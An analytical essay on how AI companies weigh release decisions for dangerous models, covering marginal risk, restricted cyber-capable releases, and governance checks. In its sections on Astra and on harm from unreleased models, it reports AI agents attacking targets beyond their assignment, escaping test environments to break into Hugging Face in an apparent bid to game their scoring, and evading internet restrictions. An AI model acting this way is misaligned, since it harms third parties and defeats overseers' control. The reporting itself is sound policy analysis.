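Kapoor and colleagues use a six-step method to assess how much risk open models add. An analyst names a specific threat, works out how serious it already is, and checks how well existing defences cope with it. She then looks for evidence that the model makes the threat worse, asks how hard it would be to defend against the added risk, and states her assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues found that most of the research then available skipped some of these steps, so it could not show how much risk open models added. This finding did not establish that the risk was low.

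A developer has to choose a baseline to compare its model with. For biological weapons, OpenAI's High threshold depends on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for entirely new weapons makes the comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Because these baselines are fixed, a model can't look safer just because other dangerous models have appeared since. But when OpenAI's advisory group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the risk from models other companies have released, so that baseline changes as new models come out.

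OpenAI goes further if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It may then change the safeguards it requires of itself, but only after rigorously confirming what the rival has done, and only on three conditions:

- The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI must acknowledge publicly that it is making the change.
- Its safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's, and it must share information to support this claim.

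Williams and Freund explain that if Anthropic goes ahead partly because its marginal risk is low, its policy requires both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the Risk Report. This is stricter than OpenAI's clause about who decides, but less strict about what the company must show. Google DeepMind has no exact counterpart, but it describes its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, which will protect society only if other developers adopt similar ones.

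There is a reasonable case for such clauses. Suppose a rival's unprotected model already answers any question about viruses. A careful developer that keeps blocking such questions will annoy honest biologists, while a criminal can use the rival's model. The careful developer's release might carry a 2% chance of serious misuse if it were the only such model, but add only 0.3 percentage points to that risk once the rival's is available. Keeping its safeguards at full strength would then add little safety and might drive more users to the careless company.

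Considering only marginal risk becomes a problem when every company does it. Suppose the first model brings a 1% yearly chance of serious misuse, and nine other companies then release slightly more capable models that each add half a percentage point. Each company can truthfully say that its marginal risk is small, but the total has reached 5.5%. If society would have accepted at most 3%, the fifth of those nine companies and everyone after it should have held back. A rule about marginal risk would not have shown this, because it compares each model with a world that earlier releases have already made more dangerous.

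OpenAI's conditions limit this drift but don't prevent it. A company can easily keep stronger safeguards than a rival that has almost none, and if it considers one change at a time, it may never find a meaningful increase in risk. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic can at least use its Risk Reports to say that the risk from the whole industry is unacceptably high, even as it decides to proceed. But such a warning doesn't require any company, including Anthropic, to stop. A limit on total risk would solve the problem in principle, but someone would have to divide the allowed risk among competing companies.

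### Rare catastrophes and everyday benefits

Benefits arrive every day and are nearly certain, while the worst harms may never happen but could be permanent. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, studied this trade-off in "The A.I. Dilemma", published in 2024. In his simplest model, society uses advanced AI for *T* years and then stops. While it does, consumption grows at a rate *g*, and each year there is a chance *δ* that AI kills everyone. Society should choose *T* to make this as large as possible:

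e^(−*δT*) × *u*(*c*₀e^(*gT*))

The first factor is the chance that people survive. The second is how well off each of them is, given consumption that starts at *c*₀. It is worth going on for another year as long as

*g* > *δ* × *v*

where *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones takes *v* to be about 6 in the United States today, because people there value a year of life at roughly six times what they spend in a year. He assumes that AI would raise growth to 10% a year, with a 1% yearly chance of extinction. Another year of AI then brings a gain of 10% of a year's consumption and an expected loss of 6%, so society should go ahead. But as people grow richer, they have more to lose by dying and *v* rises. When it reaches 10, they should stop.

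How soon this happens depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people consume more, which economists measure with a number *θ*. If *θ* is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. If *θ* is 2, the first doubling adds as much as all later increases combined.

| *θ* | Years of AI use | Consumption at the end, compared with today | Chance of extinction along the way |
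|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2% |

With *θ* at 1, society should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. Most people would probably find that absurd, which is a reason to doubt that *θ* is as low as 1 for gains this large. The result also depends heavily on *δ*, the yearly risk of extinction, and nobody can tell a 1% risk from a 2% one. If *δ* is 1% and *θ* is 1, society should use AI for forty years. If *δ* is 2%, the expected loss is already 12% in the first year, and society shouldn't use AI at all, whatever *θ* is.

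Jones also considers AI that helps people live longer, and concludes that society should then accept much more risk. Extra years of life don't lose their value as extra consumption does, and the gain and the loss from extinction are both counted in years of life. This result is relevant to the companies' arguments, which rely heavily on curing diseases. But a developer who appeals to cures should explain how a particular model would help to find them, because the benefits of AI in general don't all come from every model, such as a better shopping chatbot.

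Jones's simple model leaves out future generations. Someone who thinks extinction is bad partly because it prevents billions of later lives would set *v* far higher and stop much sooner. The model also represents a single choice for all of humanity, whereas a company decides about one release at a time, and small risks add up over many releases. If each release carries an independent 2% chance of serious misuse, there is about an even chance that at least one of 35 releases leads to it. At 0.6% each, the chance is 19%. A company that weighs every release separately can be right each time by its own figures and still expose the public to a total risk that it would never have accepted in a single decision.

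### When the gains and the harms fall on different people

Adding up benefits and harms ignores how they are distributed. A developer receives part of the benefit as revenue and bears only a little of the harm. Suppose it keeps 20% of the benefit in the earlier example and would suffer 1% of a harm of 50,000 units. To the developer, immediate release is then worth 230 units, starting with partners 195, and waiting 177.5. Immediate release is the best option for the developer but the worst for society as a whole. The developer can reach this result without lying, just by being a bit too optimistic wherever the evidence is unclear.

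Users, like shareholders, can gain from a release at other people's expense. A programmer may save hours each week with a model that also helps a criminal empty a pensioner's bank account. The programmer's gain might be larger than the pensioner's loss, but he won't compensate her, and she never agreed to the exchange. This is a good argument for thresholds for harm, like the legal limit on poison in a river, which a factory usually can't exceed by showing that its customers gain more than the people downstream lose.

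Threshold rules can also harm people by delaying useful models. If a model would help doctors diagnose a rare disease, some patients will die during a three-month delay, and they no more agreed to that than people harmed by a release did. Those deaths count under a weighing rule but not under a threshold rule, so a threshold rule is easiest to defend when the delay is short or when the people who need the model most can have it early.

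A release decision also depends on which harms its thresholds cover. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI closely tracks a danger only if the harm would be severe and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The framework leaves out political persuasion, for example, which OpenAI handles through other policies. If AI-written fraud cost a million people $1,000 each, the total would be $1 billion, far below the framework's level of severe harm. Because the losses would come from many separate crimes, they might not count as a single incident under OpenAI's other framework either. Harm spread over many people could therefore grow quite large without blocking a release.

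### The cost of waiting while others act

A careful developer may also worry about who will act while it waits. It may cause a catastrophe if it moves too fast, but moving too slowly may only let someone less careful take the lead. Holden Karnofsky called this the AI deployment problem in his 2022 essay "Racing through a minefield", which compared AI developers to people racing one another across a minefield where one person's mistake could kill them all.

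Competition is a reason to release sooner when doing so would keep a rival from releasing. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that serious misuse would cause 50,000 units of harm, and that a careless rival will rush out a model unless the developer releases now. If the rival's model would add one percentage point to the chance of serious misuse, releasing now avoids 500 units of expected harm. It avoids none of that harm if the rival will release its model whatever the developer does.

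| Option | No rival | Rival releases only if the developer holds back | Rival releases anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 200 | 200 | −300 |
| Wait three months | 650 | 150 | 150 |
| Partners first, then everyone | 690 | 190 | 190 |

If the developer's delay is what brings the rival in, releasing at once becomes the best option, though only just. If the rival is coming anyway, everything gets worse, but the ranking is the same as it was with no rival at all. So "others will release it anyway" is a poor reason to hurry. The developer needs to believe that its own delay would make others behave worse, and that is much harder to know. (The rival's model might also make the developer's own release less dangerous at the margin, by giving criminals the same abilities first, but then it is the rival's release that matters, and the developer can wait to see whether it happens.)

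Karnofsky thought a developer had options besides deploying or waiting. It can work on making its systems safe, warn others about dangers it has found, and keep its methods and model weights away from careless people. It can try to persuade its rivals to slow down together. It can also support monitoring that would catch reckless projects, or deploy its systems mainly to defend against dangerous ones. A developer can do most of these things while holding a model back, and would want to use three extra months for several of them.

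A common threshold would address the problem more directly. In their statement of November 2026, Altman and Brockman propose requiring every developer to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each level of capability. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that they want common standards so that developers who put safety first don't lose out to competitors, and that they say OpenAI's pause in September put it at a competitive disadvantage. If everyone had to meet the same standard, a less careful company couldn't take advantage of another's delay.

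That requires a measure of capability that all developers accept. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Perplexity is easy to calculate and hard to dispute, but it is only loosely related to danger. Z.ai says GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base model, so a threshold based on that model's perplexity would have treated them the same, even though GLM-5.3 was much better at hacking.

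## What companies did with models they judged too dangerous for general release

In 2019 OpenAI held GPT-2 back because of possible harms that nobody had yet seen. The risk was easier to demonstrate with the most dangerous models of 2026, which had already proved able to find and exploit serious software flaws before the public had access to the models. Models from three developers are similar enough to compare directly.

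| | Anthropic's Mythos models | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Z.ai's GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What caused concern | Turning software flaws into complete attacks | Hacking ability at OpenAI's "Critical" level | Finding and exploiting flaws |
| Who got access first | About 50 organisations, announced on 7 April | A limited set of organisations, on 3 September | Vetted security partners, for the most sensitive functions |
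| Wait before wider release | Nine weeks from the announcement | One day for some paying customers | Two weeks for the weights, as planned in August |
| What the company still restricted afterwards | Most hacking functions | Advanced hacking functions | Nothing it could enforce on a downloaded copy |

### Anthropic's Mythos models

According to Constantin, Amodei says Anthropic first had models of this class in February. On 7 April the company announced one of them, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it did not plan a general release.

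After finding a flaw, an attacker must write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to make a computer do something it shouldn't, and may have to combine several exploits before reaching anything valuable. Anthropic was most concerned that Mythos Preview could do these later steps too, and join them into a complete attack, as Cheng, Lucas and colleagues explained in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (2026).

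Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company withheld a model from general release and instead gave it to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. The model found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

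Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*, supported the restriction. The security expert Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the project a "fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in building exploits. Schneier and Epoch AI could both be right, because Schneier was writing about finding flaws, while the benchmarks mostly measure exploiting them. Outside tests therefore support Anthropic's main reason for caution, but most figures for what defenders achieved come from Anthropic.

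### What defenders did with the time

By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in important software, according to an update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic did not say how many of these the partners had repaired in total. It had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can inspect and volunteers often maintain.

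| Open-source flaws of high or critical severity, 22 May | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview estimated | 6,202 |
| People had checked | 1,752 |
| They confirmed as real and at least high in severity | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported to maintainers (some unchecked) | 530 |
| Maintainers had repaired | 75 |

Six outside security firms did most of the checking. If the rest of the 6,202 prove real and serious at the same rate, the total will be nearly 3,900. Maintainers had fixed about 2% of that number.

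Schneier found the low number of repairs suspicious and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without publishing the details. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold the details of each flaw, since they would help attackers until users had installed the repair, but an outside auditor could still check the totals. Anthropic gave three explanations for the low number. Maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time was still left. Some had probably made repairs without announcing them. Maintainers also had too much to do, and several told Anthropic they were short of capacity, while some asked it to slow down its reports.

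If maintainers can't repair flaws as fast as they are reported, a model that finds more flaws mostly makes the queue longer. Suppose the maintainers of a group of projects can repair 40 flaws a month and receive 100 reports a month. After five months, 300 flaws are waiting. If a stronger model doubles the reports, 800 are waiting after the same period. The maintainers may still be better off, because they can repair the worst flaws first, but they must read twice as many reports to find them.

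Organisations that could repair their own code did much better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic also says that its business customers repaired more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model on general sale. Anthropic doesn't say how serious those flaws were, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the 75 open-source repairs. But it suggests that having engineers who could change the code mattered more than using the strongest model.

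Anthropic seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, said the company would gradually move its support from finding flaws towards reporting and repairing them. Anthropic also added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, which were mostly missing from the first group.

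### The release and suspension of Fable 5

In the same statement, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities. One week later, on 9 June, it released those abilities in Claude Fable 5. The restricted Claude Mythos 5, which went to Glasswing partners, is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic says it had doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before the launch, so the safeguards may have been almost ready on 2 June, or Anthropic may have settled for less than it had wanted. Outsiders cannot tell, because Anthropic had not published a standard that the safeguards had to meet.

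Fable 5 relies heavily on classifiers that block dangerous requests. Many requests are ambiguous, because a programmer looking for flaws in her own code asks much the same questions as an attacker. Anthropic therefore made the classifiers block many requests that were probably harmless, and made this safety margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Such a margin also blocks more harmless requests. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 out of a million requests come from attackers. A narrow classifier blocks 90 of the attackers' requests and 1% of everyone else's, or about 10,000 harmless requests. A wider one blocks 99 of the attackers' requests and 5% of the rest, or about 50,000. The wider classifier stops nine more dangerous requests but blocks about 40,000 more harmless ones. When attackers are rare, widening a classifier will usually block far more additional harmless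 requests than dangerous ones.

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the order gave no specific details of the government's concern.

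Anthropic later gave the reason in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which says that Amazon researchers had found a way round the safeguards. They had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says all eight other models it tested, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. If so, the marginal risk was close to zero. Anthropic was judging its own product, although it says that CAISI, the government's testing centre, also found the old and new safeguards extremely strong.

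The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts ordinary programming more often. The suspension had also affected defenders. A group of American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, but on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for other partners, including foreign ones.

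### How long the head start lasted

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 nearly matched Mythos Preview's hacking ability within a month. In a test by Britain's AISI, GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company in two of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for Mythos Preview. No earlier model had completed it. Ten attempts per model are far too few to show which is better. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that defenders were losing their head start faster than expected.

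That is true of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, but the defenders' lead over criminals depends on whether a rival keeps its own safeguards. A second closed model with strong safeguards can even help, because more defenders can use it. OpenAI also offered GPT-5.5-Cyber, a separate version for security work. OpenAI made this version more permissive in June, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

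Open weights are a greater threat to the head start. In July, American and British government testers found that the open-weight model Kimi K3 could not achieve the most serious kind of exploit on any of 41 tasks. The most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it on an average of 20, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. On 2 June, Anthropic expected many rivals to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. About ten weeks later, in August, the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which was close to that class.

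In Anthropic's tests, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April, but was well behind the newer Mythos 5. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) published the tests on 29 September in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. GLM-5.3 built complete exploits for Google Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56, according to Kumari (2026) in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Mythos 5 completed 247 attack-building tasks in a six-hour test, compared with 130 for GLM-5.3.

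Z.ai did postpone the release of the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It also trained the model to refuse malicious tasks and published a list of 2,436 flaws it had found in 269 open-source projects. But Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get round the safeguards in 64 to 100% of simulated attacks, and none of these techniques worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells closed models and gains if people distrust open ones, so its tests deserve some suspicion. CAISI, which has no such interest, also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

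If Z.ai kept to its schedule, the first Glasswing partners had nearly five months with Mythos Preview before anyone could download GLM-5.3. Organisations that joined in June had about three. For everyone else, the adaptation buffer was only advance warning. They could use weaker models in the meantime, and they benefited when a partner repaired software they used, as long as they installed the update. Installing updates became more urgent. When Anthropic gave a smaller version of GLM-5.3 public information about two known flaws, the model built a working exploit for $20.40, with 20 minutes of a person's attention.

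### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI warned on 7 August that it could not rule out Astra reaching the "Critical" threshold for hacking, and it gave the model that rating on 1 September. No OpenAI model had reached this level before, according to Horne (2026) in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September. The next day, it gave access to business customers and to subscribers paying $100 or $200 a month, according to Hall (2026) in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*.

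OpenAI could move this fast because it withheld some functions rather than the whole model. The public version refuses advanced hacking tasks, such as writing a working exploit to prove that a flaw is real. OpenAI plans to gradually let vetted security specialists do such work through a programme called Daybreak, according to the Bulgarian newspaper Standart's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*. Anthropic had already adopted a similar arrangement. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that when Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to everyone on 1 September, it limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences.

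A split release gives ordinary users the benefits sooner, but it makes the defenders' head start depend on the model's refusals. Vetted defenders may be ahead for months if criminals can't get round the refusals, but the head start ends once someone finds a general way round them, which could be as early as the second day. To misuse Mythos Preview, a criminal would first have had to steal the model or get into a partner's account. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), OpenAI adopts Brockman's phrase "defenders window" for this time to adapt, but doesn't estimate how long it will last.

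Two tests of whether Astra stays within its assignment give opposite results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test that gave models difficult or impossible tasks and recorded whether they went beyond the target they had permission to attack. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did this 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. AISI tested an early version of Astra in a complete simulation, with OpenAI's classifiers switched off. According to The Next Web, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment without being asked in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

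Both results could be accurate. OpenAI designed its test in response to one incident, and a developer that has studied a particular failure is likely to have reduced it. AISI counted completed attacks, which require skill as well as a tendency to stray from the assignment, so some of Astra's higher figure may reflect better hacking ability. Even so, the AISI result is a good reason not to rely on the zero in OpenAI's announcement. The AISI result is weak evidence of what ordinary customers could make Astra do, because they can't switch off the classifiers.

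### GPT-6.1 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. At the end of September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company was shelving the release because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Only weeks earlier, OpenAI had announced that the previous version no longer exceeded its scope. Shelving the release showed more restraint than launching GPT-6 Astra with part of it blocked, but employees may still be using the new model internally.

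Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and restricted access to it at first, as Business Today reported. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the same month that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat.

These two cases are weaker evidence of caution. A company may start with a few customers because it is short of computing power or wants to correct faults before a wider launch. Meta's reason rests on Zuckerberg's word, and he gave it while implying that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. To judge either decision, outsiders would need to know what ability or failure the company found and how it responded before going ahead. Anthropic and OpenAI published much more about Mythos and Astra, which is partly why there is more to criticise in those cases.

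### Harm from models that nobody had released

A withheld model can still do harm while its developer tests or trains it. The developer has to find out how dangerous the model is, and the most informative test of hacking ability is to give it hacking tasks with its safeguards off. If the test environment isn't properly isolated, the model may attack real systems.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on building exploits got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, which seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test would score them. Standart reports that an internal research model, which OpenAI never intended to release, played the main part.

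Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found four days later that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI's decision not to sell the model therefore did not protect Hugging Face from it.

Anthropic also disclosed, on 30 July, that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. The models included Mythos 5, which only selected partners could then use, and an internal model. Anthropic blamed badly configured tests, and in September it disclosed a fourth hacking incident. Training can cause such incidents as well. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an OpenAI agent got past restrictions on internet access during a training run and asked an outside chatbot questions.

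The harm in these cases seems to have been limited, but the companies supplied much of the evidence for that. The incidents also weaken the case that keeping a model internal is safer than releasing it. Longer internal use gives staff more time to find the model's faults, but it also leaves more time for those faults to cause harm. Which effect is larger depends on monitoring and on how well the company isolates its tests.

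Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, gives the company's own account of its measures for Astra. He writes that OpenAI began to monitor everything the model did, including its written reasoning, and required it to pass an alignment evaluation before most staff could use it.

### Who gained from restricted access and who paid for it

Organisations with many engineers gained the most. They could use Mythos Preview to find software flaws, repair them and send the repairs to their users. Some of that benefit reached people who had never heard of Project Glasswing. A hospital whose staff use Firefox is safer after Mozilla repairs it, if someone at the hospital installs the update. Anthropic chose its partners partly for this wider benefit, and estimated that, for most of those it added in June, a major attack could affect over 100 million people.

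A partner can't repair a hospital's badly configured network or outdated equipment. Few hospitals or water companies were among the first partners, and the vast majority never got access. Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, but by June it had admitted about 200 organisations. Security companies among the launch partners, such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, also got early access to a model that smaller competitors could not buy.

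Z.ai used this to argue for its own approach. Baptista and Chen report that the company said open-source developers and smaller security teams should also have advanced defensive tools, instead of leaving control to a few companies with closed models. The complaint is fair, but releasing the weights is a risky way to address it, because criminals get the same tools on the same day. Anthropic moved more slowly. In October it opened three levels of access for qualified security professionals, with fewer requests blocked at each level to suit their work.

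Volunteers lost time to a flood of reports about software they maintain for free, and programmers lost time when classifiers mistook their work for an attack. Amodei says Anthropic probably gave up a large part of a lead of several months, which he lists among the company's sacrifices. Nobody outside the company can check how much revenue that lead would have brought in, but GPT-5.5's results make it plausible that the lead was shrinking while Mythos Preview was off the market.

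The restrictions therefore helped organisations that could repair their own software to adapt. For much open-source software, the main result by the end of May was a longer list of known flaws. The later "Black October" disclosures are harder to interpret. They could mean that important software still had many security flaws six months after Project Glasswing began. They could also mean that the searches were working, since researchers usually publish a flaw only after someone has had time to repair it.

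Anthropic might have achieved more in the same five months by spending differently. It offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. The real imbalance is smaller, because partners can use the model to fix flaws as well as find them, and free use costs Anthropic less than the list price. But by May it was clear that open-source projects were short of people, and larger donations could have paid for more.

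## Who should judge whether a release is responsible

Anthropic chose which organisations could use Mythos Preview, and two months later it decided that its safeguards were good enough to offer similar abilities to everyone. Even someone who agrees with both decisions may doubt that the company selling the model should have made them. The case for that doubt has three premises:

1. The company makes money by releasing models.
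2. It holds most of the evidence about how dangerous they are.
3. It writes the standard they have to meet.

When the evidence is unclear, the company has a reason to favour release, and outsiders will struggle to tell whether it decided wrongly.

Drug companies also profit from their products and run their own trials, but a regulator decides what the trials must show. AI companies mostly decide for themselves what their own tests must show, and they hold most of the evidence. If AISI had not tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra, the public would have had only OpenAI's more reassuring result.

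### How much depends on the next model

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). To list, it had to publish a prospectus, which gives outsiders their best view so far of a frontier developer's incentives. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic tells investors its success depends largely on continuing to develop the most capable models.

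Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of the last quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, and 80% of that is about $1 billion a week. A delayed release would cost less than this because many customers would keep using older models. But most customers pay by use, and five of them provide about a quarter of the revenue, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). Muppidi and Hirsch (2026), in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*, add that many customers could reduce or cancel their spending at any time.

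Anthropic can't cut its costs so easily. By the end of September it had committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, with $69.8 billion due within a year, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). But it also had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments before the listing. Although it has a strong motive to release quickly, it could therefore afford to hold back a model for some months.

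The prospectus also has 94 pages of risk factors, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list risks partly to protect themselves if investors sue, so the warning is weaker evidence of what Anthropic believes than it might seem.

Outsiders know less about OpenAI's finances. Stan (2026) reported in June, in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, that OpenAI and Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public within the same fortnight. But OpenAI now plans to wait until 2027, according to Yeni Şafak. Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion in September, close to Anthropic's rate of sales in the third quarter. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* says that OpenAI's losses kept growing in the second quarter despite record revenue. Without a public prospectus, outsiders can't work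 out how much of that revenue depends on new models.

### What the companies' own checks can block

Both companies have given some people the job of putting the public's interest ahead of profit. These people have very different powers.

| Check | What it can do about a release | Publicly known use |
|---|---|---|
| Public benefit corporation status (both companies) | Lets directors refuse a profitable release for the public's sake | Delays and restricted releases, though an ordinary company could have chosen these too |
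| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most directors, and must approve certain Risk Reports | Has elected directors, with no known veto |
| OpenAI's foundation | Appoints and removes the company's directors | The nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in 2023, but he returned within five days |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Can require more safeguards or halt a release | None known |

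The directors of a public benefit corporation must balance stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states the company's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The balancing duty protects directors who delay a model but puts little pressure on them to do so. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that the legal form doesn't make directors directly accountable to anyone except stockholders. Under Delaware law, only stockholders can sue to enforce the duty, so a hospital harmed by a release can't. In a listed company, the stockholders who sue must hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

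Anthropic created the Trust to fill that gap. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, and they elect four of the seven directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trustees can't dismiss the chief executive themselves and would have to act through the board. They come closest to having a veto over a model when a Risk Report relies on marginal risk, because they must approve the report.

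The seven co-founders also have a good deal of power, because they jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the vote on most matters, including the election of the other three directors. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compared drafts of Anthropic's prospectus and found no such share in the first one. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, the founders lose this share only after the company that holds it has included fewer than three of them for 90 days, followed by a 450-day transition. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He also thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

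The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that the safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board has two members, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. Both have run large organisations, but neither is known for work on AI safety, so they probably rely on Anthropic's staff to tell them how dangerous a model is.

OpenAI's rules are stricter, at least as written. The company reorganised in October 2025 under agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. On safety and security, its directors may consider only the company's mission, not stockholders' returns. The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can halt a release even if the company's own thresholds would allow it.

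However, the people who supervise OpenAI are not very separate from the people who run it. When the new structure began, almost all of the charitable foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, including Altman. The foundation owned about 26% of the company, so it gains when the company's value rises. OpenAI paused training several times in 2026 and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but outsiders don't know whether the committee had any part in those decisions.

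### The removal and return of Sam Altman

The only serious test of such a device came on 17 November 2023, when the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman, as it had a clear legal right to do. The board said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with it, but gave the public no examples.

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and its supplier of computing power, offered Altman and his colleagues jobs. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept the offer. The employees also had money at stake, because a planned sale of their shares valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had voted to remove him, left the board.

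The board wasn't trying to stop a particular model. WilmerHale, a law firm the board hired to review Altman's dismissal, found that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused it. Toner gave a somewhat different account in 2024, saying that Altman had provided the board with inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. If she is right, the directors had no chance to judge the company's most influential release beforehand.

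The episode therefore reveals a lot about whether a board could enforce its judgement of a model, but little about how good that judgement would be. A right to dismiss the chief executive gives a board much less power if the staff can leave with him and an investor is ready to pay them. The directors also weakened their position by explaining so little. A detailed public account might have kept at least some of the staff on their side.

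Anthropic's trustees could face the same problem, since its employees now hold shares in a company worth about $2 trillion. The trustees might get more support than OpenAI's board did, if Amodei is right that many people join Anthropic because of its safety practices. Nobody will know until the Trust and the founders openly disagree about a decision that would cost the company a lot of money.

### Outside assessors and audits

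Amodei proposed embedding evaluators in every frontier company. They would report incidents, check that the company keeps its safety commitments, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to this.

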